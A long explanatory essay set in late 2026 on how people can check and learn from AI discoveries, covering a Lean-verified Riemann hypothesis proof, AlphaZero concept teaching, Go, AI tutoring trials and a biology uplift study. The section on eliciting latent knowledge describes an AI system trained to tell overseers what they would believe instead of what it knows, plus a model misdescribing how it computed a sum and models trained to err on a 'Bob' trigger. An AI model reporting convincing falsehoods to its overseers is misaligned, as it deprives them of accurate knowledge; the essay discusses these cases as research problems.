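Alpöge released no conventional paper in November, only a four-page note and the code, so his proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean from the start. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or about 24 years of full-time reading. (Some newspapers reported a version of 250,000 pages, but that figure came from a joke, for which Alpöge apologised.)

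The most important thing to check was the statement of the hypothesis, and his critics had an advantage because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added it well before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The Lean statement also has to exclude *s* = 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires a value.

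That statement would be worthless if Mathlib defined zeta wrongly. But Loeffler and Stoll used the same body of definitions to prove known theorems, including one from 1837 about prime numbers in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made some of those proofs fail. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

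Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file without errors and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also ran the proof through separately developed checkers. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. A third checker stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them once he raised the limit.

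The certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued on 21 November covers the statement as well as the proof. It is backed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and the library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the communities ran their checks on an "inert export", a plain record of the proof's steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

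Some doubt remains because all the checkers follow the same logical rules. A contradiction in those rules could lead them all to accept a false result, and Gödel showed that a system like this can't prove its own consistency. But such a contradiction would threaten much of modern mathematics, not just this theorem. A long proof by a person usually gets much less scrutiny. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a serious gap that took about a year to repair.

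It therefore seems reasonable to rely on the Riemann hypothesis now, and on the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it. The same goes for the generalised version that Alpöge proved, though it covers only one family of related functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times reported that the institute's president told the BBC the rules were written "in a pre-AI era".

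### Testing what nobody can prove

Whether a drug lowers blood pressure depends on how human bodies happen to work, so nobody can prove it from axioms. Researchers have to give the drug to some people and a placebo to others, then compare the results. Doctors came to trust anaesthesia and lithium by observing their effects in patients, long before anyone could explain them. A large, well-run trial can be very good evidence, but it is weaker than a formal proof even when the researchers make no mistakes.

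A drug trial covers only the people who take part. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 people. If ten million people then took the drug, about 10,000 of them could suffer liver failure. Freivalds' checker has a chance of catching any error because she can draw her random list from all the possible lists, but researchers can't draw a random sample of next year's patients, who may be older or take other medicines.

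A machine that suggests a huge number of ideas makes each successful test less convincing. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 drugs, of which 100 work. If trials detect 80% of the drugs that work and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't, 80 good drugs and 495 useless ones will pass, so only about 14% of the drugs that pass will work. A second, independent trial of those 575 drugs would raise the figure to about 72%, and a third to about 98%, but each trial takes time and needs more patients. An explanation could help researchers rule out many of the useless drugs before any trials.

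A trial can measure the wrong thing, just as a formal statement in Lean can express the wrong claim. In the 1980s doctors gave some patients drugs after a heart attack to suppress extra heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did this very well, but when researchers counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

Predictions from AI can fail for similar reasons. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital. More tests on X-rays from the same hospitals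 would not have revealed the problem, but someone who knew how the network reached its answers could have predicted it.

Because trials leave these gaps, regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, but a danger can still take years to show up. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 after trials in thousands of patients, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by the time its maker withdrew it in 2004. The withdrawal came after a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

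## Whether experts can be taught what a machine has learned

To foresee the problems that tests miss, people may have to learn what a machine has learned. Some of the best evidence that they can do this comes from board games, where machines have been better than people for years and a player's improvement is fairly easy to measure.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and its search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for chess ideas that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

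When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, which is a set of weights, one for each number. If you multiply each number by its weight and add up the results, the total shows how strongly the idea is present. Other researchers had found the directions for familiar chess ideas by collecting positions that contained them, but nobody can collect examples of an unknown idea.

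Schut and colleagues used the search program instead. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. If an idea explains the preference, its total should be higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of a rejected one (or lower, if the plan is to avoid something). Many sets of weights may meet this condition, so the computer picks the set with the smallest combined size, which leaves most weights at zero.

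Suppose a layer produced only three numbers: 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line, and 2, 1 and 3 in the rejected one. The simplest explanation puts all the weight on the second number. The real layers had 16,384 numbers, but the problem is convex, so a computer can keep improving its answer without getting stuck on one that is only better than similar answers.

Many of the directions found this way were useless because they applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried teaching each direction to an early version of AlphaZero. They collected more positions that fitted the direction, and picked an early version that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions.

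The researchers then checked whether each remaining direction was new. They tried to rebuild it from patterns in the network's response to human games, and again from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, and 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both stages. The test of novelty is limited, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

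The four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, each first worked on puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
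| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that the pawn had moved forward, which left Black's king a little weaker. White could therefore give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing after that exchange.

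The study suggests that experts can learn something from a machine through only a few examples, without verbal explanation. But no grandmaster took the second test without the lessons, so scores may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because the grandmasters had merely learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the study a proof of concept. A comparison group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as one of the networks did.

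Even if the grandmasters learned to apply the ideas, that is only part of understanding them. The researchers asked the players for their thoughts but scored only their moves, and they admit that their own descriptions of the ideas may be incomplete. Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because AlphaZero's code is private.

### What Go players learned

A much larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), looked at what happened when a whole profession got access to superhuman programs. It examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the best move available. A move that gave a 52% chance when the best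 move gave 55% scored 97 out of 100.

The scores changed little for 66 years. They rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs appeared the following year. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates the gain adds up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

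Players also became better at playing new moves. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that departed from every earlier game on record. Before 2016, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points, and the new moves came earlier in the game.

The timing doesn't prove that the programs were responsible, but another study had a useful comparison group. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players who could use the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who couldn't use them, did not.

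Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next, but moves 21 to 50 still improved. Players also responded better when an opponent had just made a move that KataGo would not have chosen.

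These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they could have memorised shorter sequences of moves. One learned for a corner of the board can come up in many games that are otherwise new. For example, teachers used to warn against invading a corner very early at the 3-3 point. The programs played this move and professionals soon copied it, which a player can do without knowing why it works.

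*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's far more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying its solutions. Players probably both copied moves and learned principles, but we can't tell from their moves how much they did of each. Players haven't caught up with the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

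People can also keep what they have learned from a machine after the machine is removed. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people played a game in which they chose ten moves through a network and gained or lost points with each move. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the highest-scoring links. Only one of the 600 people who played in groups without machines discovered it.

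In 15 other groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had found the strategy. Later players were all human, and each learned by watching somebody from the previous generation. In nine of these groups the strategy lasted through all four later generations, but when the researchers asked for a written description, only about 30% to 50% of the people in each generation mentioned accepting losses. The strategy fits in one sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about ideas that are difficult to learn.

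### Physics experiments designed by computer

The physicist Mario Krenn has been trying to learn from machines for about ten years. His programs design experiments, and other software confirms that the designs should work. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that a design that solves a problem no human could solve must contain ideas people can learn from. One of these ideas, from 2017, was a new way to entangle photons, or link them so that they must be described as a single system. The physicists usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked.

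They made this easier by changing how the program represented its designs. Theseus, which they introduced in 2021, draws an experiment as points joined by lines. Each point is a path to a detector, and each line is a source that sends a pair of photons along two paths. For every detector to receive one photon, the lines for the sources that fire must together touch each point exactly once.

With four points in a square, this can happen if the top and bottom sources fire or if the left and right ones do. Suppose the top and bottom sources emit red photons and the left and right ones emit blue. If nothing else reveals which pair fired, the four photons are in a combination of all red and all blue, so they are entangled. Theseus removes every unnecessary line, and physicists can usually understand the remaining graph immediately. In one case, they immediately saw how to extend a solution from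 particles with two possible states to particles with many.

This approach doesn't always succeed. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. More than a dozen of the designs should be more sensitive than the ones people had developed over 20 to 30 years. After half a year of analysis, the researchers could calculate how well the designs would perform but didn't understand why they worked. They may have missed a general principle, or there may be none to find, since a design can also outperform others through many small adjustments.

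Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside a machine is the best way to learn from it, because students don't learn by examining their teacher's brain. They propose a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, draw diagrams, set exercises and track what its students understood. They had not seen any practical effort to build one.

### Looking inside biological models

Biologists have nevertheless learned a few things by looking inside models. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then check which proteins or stretches of DNA activate each entry and try to work out what it stands for.

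In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou reported that many entries from a protein model matched features that biologists already knew, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. One entry that matched a known pattern was also active in a protein whose database record didn't mention the pattern, and the record turned out to be incomplete.

The same year, researchers from the Arc Institute and the company Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. They found an entry that responded to viral DNA in the genomes of bacteria, and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in CRISPR. Biologists only recognised in 2005 that those pieces came from viruses. If the model had existed in 2000, looking inside it might have given them an important clue.

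In January 2026, Goodfire announced a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers had examined a model, built by the start-up Prima Mente, for detecting the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, and the researchers used this finding to build a much simpler test, which they said also worked on a separate group of patients. But fragment lengths can depend on how a laboratory handles blood samples, so the model may have made the same sort of mistake as the pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals. Other hospitals need to repeat the test to check for this.

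Entries are easiest to interpret when they match something biologists have already named. An entry without a match may be a discovery or noise, and researchers usually need experiments to find out which.

### Why asking the system may not be enough

Asking a language model what it has found would be much simpler. But in 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI system may have information that people need, but training it to answer questions may teach it to tell people what they would believe anyway.

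"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system has followed the thief's actions and can tell that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video would think it was still there. The owners want to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" honestly, but they can reward correct answers only when they know what happened.

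The system could learn to report what it has worked out about the vault, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. Both methods give the right answer whenever the owners know the truth, so training on such cases can't distinguish between them. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled. If the owners were fooled in a few of the training examples, predicting what a person would say would score better.

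The same could happen in science. Suppose an AI system discovers that a drug works in a way that contradicts the textbooks, but its developers have trained it to give explanations that experts find convincing. The textbook explanation would probably earn a higher score than the true one, so the experts would learn nothing new and might give the drug to the wrong patients.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human writing and developed its own way of doing it during training, so the wrong explanation needn't have been an attempt to deceive anyone.

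Researchers can sometimes get around the problem by measuring a model's internal state directly. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple measurement of the models' internal states often still revealed the right answer. But the researchers could tell that their method worked only because they already knew the right answers. They couldn't check it this way on a discovery that was new to everybody.

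A more practical test is whether an explanation helps people do something they couldn't do before. If it only repeats what experts already believe, it shouldn't make them any better at predicting the results of new experiments, or at solving new puzzles as the grandmasters did. A false explanation can still pass this test. The theory of the planets before Kepler was wrong, but people who learned it could predict where Mars would be.

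### Explaining the proofs of 2026

In mathematics, people can use Lean to check many of the claims in an explanation. But Lean can't identify which of a proof's thousands of steps contain the important idea, so somebody still has to find it.

Sernau and colleagues' shorter version of the Riemann proof is easier to study, but shortening the code doesn't necessarily make the idea clearer. Holtz's unfinished derivation for human readers is a more direct attempt to explain the result. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sees the original proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people built, according to Vedomosti's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times article. If she is right, experts already know many of the concepts they need to follow it.

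Some of the other proofs have had less attention. Dongryul Kim, who works with Caraiani, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. The proof simplified his work but gave no clear reason why the result was true, and he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anybody understood it yet. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better understood, thanks to Dana Moshkovitz's explanation.

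In late October OpenAI also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. People dispute how much the proof establishes. A group of physicists released the code with an assessment, but held back a 1,147-page explanation while they tried to understand it themselves. Within hours, other groups had set AI agents to work on the code and begun to publish similar explanations.

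It is unclear how much such explanations help. The anonymous mathematician in Planet Musings found that GPT Pro explained proofs well. Marcus du Sautoy, who says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, is also optimistic. But mathematicians learned very little from OpenAI's paper on fluid flow, whose argument differs from the one Lean checked.

The work that followed Claude's two-thirds theorem is more encouraging, though AI may have done some of it. A fairer test, similar to the one the grandmasters took, would have mathematicians try related problems without AI help before and after reading an AI-written explanation. A comparison group would receive only the statement of the theorem.

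## Whether people who are not experts can use the knowledge

Grandmasters and mathematicians have years of training to help them understand what a machine shows them. Most people have no training in most subjects and little time to get any, but they rely on expert knowledge every day. How much they need to know to use it depends on the form in which they receive it.

### Four channels

Knowledge is easiest for non-experts to use when it comes as a finished product, such as a drug. A person with HIV has to take pills regularly and collect more before they run out, but doesn't need to know how the pills stop the virus. Experts make the pills, test them and decide who should take them. Patients in a country with too few clinics can therefore miss out on a drug they could easily use.

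A public database takes much more knowledge to use. Anyone can open it, but they have to know what to look up and what to do with the answer. A farmer with sick cattle can't use the shape of a viral protein until somebody develops a vaccine from it.

Many people now get advice and teaching on demand from chatbots, which they can question in their own words. They still have to describe their problem accurately, judge the answer and act on it. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can also act for them. They then have to say what they want and be able to tell whether they got it.

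A discovery can reach people who are not experts in more than one way. In the 1960s doctors found that a drink of water, sugar and salt could save people with cholera, because sugar helps the gut absorb salt and water. Health workers handed out the ingredients in packets, but many villages in Bangladesh had none. In the 1980s the charity BRAC sent workers to more than 12 million homes to teach mothers how to mix the drink themselves, though not why it worked. BRAC paid the workers according to how much the mothers remembered.

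### What AlphaFold's database has done

Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). In 2021, Google DeepMind and its European partner, EMBL-EBI, launched a free database with about 360,000 predicted shapes from 21 species, including humans (*AlphaFold two years on*, 2024). EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predicted shapes and an online course. In March 2026, the partners added millions of predictions of how proteins fit together.

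The database has over 3.4 million users from 190 countries, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), puts over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. These countries have about a third of the users and more than four fifths of the world's people. The database's reach is wide for such a specialised tool, but the count doesn't show how many people did more than look up a protein or two.

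Most AlphaFold users are researchers, but some started with very little knowledge of the field. Hassabis and colleagues describe Alper and Taner Karagöl, Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic and have since published 15 papers. Their story is evidence that a beginner can do this, but AlphaFold's developer picked them out of three million users, so it doesn't show that many beginners will.

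It is harder to tell how much the database has changed research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new laboratory structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported this work, although *Impacts of AI in science* states that Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the method and the report. A bigger problem is that scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and energetic laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it, even though the study matched researchers with similar careers.

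Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the number of protein structures solved by experiment had hardly changed. They also compared proteins that already had a known structure in 2021 with proteins that got their first structure from AlphaFold. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Early drug research on them did not rise in the first three years, though the data are noisy and leave out experiments that drug companies keep private.

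Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn scientists towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that laboratories deposited 41% more structures of a protein if AlphaFold could predict all of it well. The increase came from proteins that people had already studied, while the number of first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. This can fit with Hill and Stein's flat total, because the 41% compares well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, and laboratories may have moved effort from the badly predicted proteins to the well-predicted ones. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

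The benefits have so far gone mainly to people who could already run a protein experiment, and patients will have to wait for the drugs. A chemist who wants to know how a new molecule would attach to a protein can't look that up and needs access to the model. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies are paying for OpenFold, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, because they don't want to depend on Google.

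### Learning with a chatbot

A chatbot can explain a protein to somebody who couldn't make sense of the database, but it can also let them avoid the effort of learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with roughly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Pupils whose version gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both versions were very successful.

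*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from millions of maths exercises on a commercial learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Turkish study.

Other experiments have had better results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in half the sessions but not in the other half. Everybody then took a five-question test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or about one extra right answer for every three students. A week later, again without AI,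 they were still 3.9 points ahead.

The gains seemed to depend on how the students used AI. Those who mostly asked for explanations were still ahead a week later, but those who had AI write the essay had lost their advantage. This would also explain the Turkish results, since a pupil who copies an answer skips the practice. But the students chose how to use AI, and going by Contractor and Reyes' percentages, probably fewer than ten mainly had it write the essay.

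In the largest of these trials, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The trial included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of answering them, and some had AI play a client whom students had to interview. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools at once or a term later.

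On exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59, because its precision depends more on the number of classes than on the number of students. The trial was also too small to identify which tools worked, so a university couldn't just copy the best one.

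AI may teach standard material about as well as a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the two on material for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and found equivalent gains. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so there could still be a modest difference. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that in British schools, pupils who had help from a Google model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Only 165 pupils took part, and Google helped run the trial.

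*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among British teenagers revising for science exams, but almost a third of them never took the final test. More of the dropouts came from the group without AI, which could have distorted the comparison.

The students in these trials learned things that many people already understood. A chatbot that explains algebra can draw on thousands of textbooks. If it had to explain a proof that no person had yet followed, it would have no existing explanations to rely on, and no teacher could correct its mistakes.

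### Business advice in Kenya

People often want advice on problems that, unlike school exercises, have no right answer. In 2023 researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, including food sellers, farmers and car wash operators. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, half got access through WhatsApp to a business adviser based on GPT-4. Four out of five had never used such a tool.

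*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect of the adviser on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Although the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, they put different suggestions into practice.

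Suppose an AI adviser tells a shopkeeper to cut prices, advertise and find a second supplier. If she already makes almost nothing on each sale, cutting prices could ruin her, but a second supplier might save her business. She has to know her costs well enough to choose between these suggestions. Owners who can do that probably already run better businesses.

A company that looked only at average profits, or at how many owners used the adviser, would miss that the adviser had hurt some owners.

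### Beginners in a laboratory

In biology, people worry about the opposite problem, that AI might help beginners too much. Part of the case for restricting dangerous knowledge rests on "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

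The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They received training only in safety and how to use a language model. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind scientists use to carry genes into cells. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters.

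Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed this core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Across all tasks, AI made a beginner an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. It seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of people managed with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

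These results are weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and GPT-5 was released only about two weeks before the trial ended. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a beginner working alone would have to find and pay for.

### Why instructions are not enough

Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. One explanation is that much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but can't fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone who can ride a bicycle can't write instructions that would be enough to teach a stranger to ride. Similarly, a beginner may learn more about handling cells by watching someone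 do it than by reading about it.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The successful laboratories had all been in touch with people who had already built the laser, through visits, phone calls or new staff. Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was easy to state once somebody had noticed it. For example, certain wires had to be short, but people whose lasers already had short wires didn't realise this mattered.

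An AI system might help a great deal with knowledge of that sort. If it had the records of a thousand failed lasers, it could tell a beginner to check the wires. It is less clear whether it could teach manual skill. But tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the trial's results. Participants did well at growing cells, which depends on careful handling and a trained eye. They did badly at assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, errors that an expert would have been more likely to notice.

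In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. The idea also describes the advantage that individual experts have, and it fits the Kenyan owners, who got similar advice and used it differently. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite research that found drug companies with more knowledge of their own got more out of AI discoveries.

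Prior knowledge seems to matter less when the task is narrow. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant in a customer-support centre helped the least experienced workers most. The assistant suggested replies to problems that the centre's best workers had solved many times. The shopkeepers in Kenya, by contrast, each had a different business, and the adviser could see only what they typed.

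People can also understand knowledge and still lack the means to use it. A biologist in a poor country can download a protein's predicted shape for free and work out which molecules might block it. But to test them, she needs the molecules themselves, living cells, reliable electricity, and eventually millions of dollars for a clinical trial. This is one reason free predictions can change basic research years before they change medicine.

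### Who uses AI now

Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 900 million, or about one person in nine. AI use varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the rest of the world. The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates but only 28% in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, so income does not fully explain the differences.

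Many people can't use a chatbot at all. According to the International Telecommunication Union, 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In low-income countries, only 23% of people used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries. For someone who lives on $3 a day, a $20 monthly subscription would take more than a fifth of their income. Free versions help, but they usually come with weaker models or tighter limits. Models also tend to work worse in languages with little written text to learn from.

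Anthropic reported in 2025 that people in countries where few used Claude were more likely to hand it a whole task than people in countries with heavy use, who more often worked through problems with it. This held even after allowing for differences in the kind of work. If Contractor and Reyes are right that students learn more by asking for explanations, a gap in skill between these countries could persist after everybody has the same tools.

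Good teaching can narrow this gap. In 2024 a World Bank team ran after-school English lessons in Nigeria in which teachers guided secondary pupils as they used Microsoft's Copilot. After six weeks, these pupils did clearly better than pupils who had not been offered the lessons. Some of that gain may have come from the extra hours with a teacher, but the Turkish experiment suggests that it also helps to have someone steer pupils away from copying answers.

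### What agents may change

With AI agents, people could do without many of the skills they need to act on advice. The parents who built Nightscout, a free system for monitoring a diabetic child's blood sugar remotely, needed a programmer to start it. A parent could now describe the problem and have an agent write the program.

Agents might do something similar for laboratory work. A beginner who could send orders to an automated laboratory, like those at Ginkgo and Molecule.one, would not need the skill to do experiments by hand. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once AI is connected to such tools. For now, these laboratories handle a limited range of tasks and still need experts, such as the chemists who worked out why Molecule.one's first round failed.

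An AI agent with access to a shop's accounts could check whether the owner could afford to cut prices, so it might give the weaker Kenyan owners better advice than a chatbot that saw only their messages. But some owners in the trial may have protected themselves by ignoring bad advice, and an agent that made the wrong decision could change every price before the owner had a chance to stop it.

People without expertise will find agents most useful when they can easily see whether the work is good. Anyone can tell whether an agent has booked the right train, but a tenant who asks one to write a legal defence may not learn that it missed a deadline until she loses her home. Agents also cost more to run than a chatbot that gives a single answer, so some people may be unable to afford a second opinion and have to accept the first result.

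The diabetes program has both kinds of problem. A parent can compare the number on her phone with the one on the child's receiver and see at once if they differ. She may not think to check what happens when the sensor loses its connection. If the program keeps displaying the last reading, the phone could show a safe number all night while the child's blood sugar falls.

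## Who controls the knowledge now, and whether control holds

At the end of 2026, a handful of companies decide who may use the most capable AI models and when other people see what those models have found. A parent, for example, can have an AI agent write her diabetes program only if the company that runs the agent lets her. The companies control the models more firmly than the findings, because other people can make the same discoveries, sometimes after hearing only a rumour.

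### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory's equations describe the three known forces other than gravity, and physicists use them to make extremely accurate predictions. But nobody had shown that an exact theory lies behind these approximate calculations. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. Mint reports that the new proof does not help with that half.

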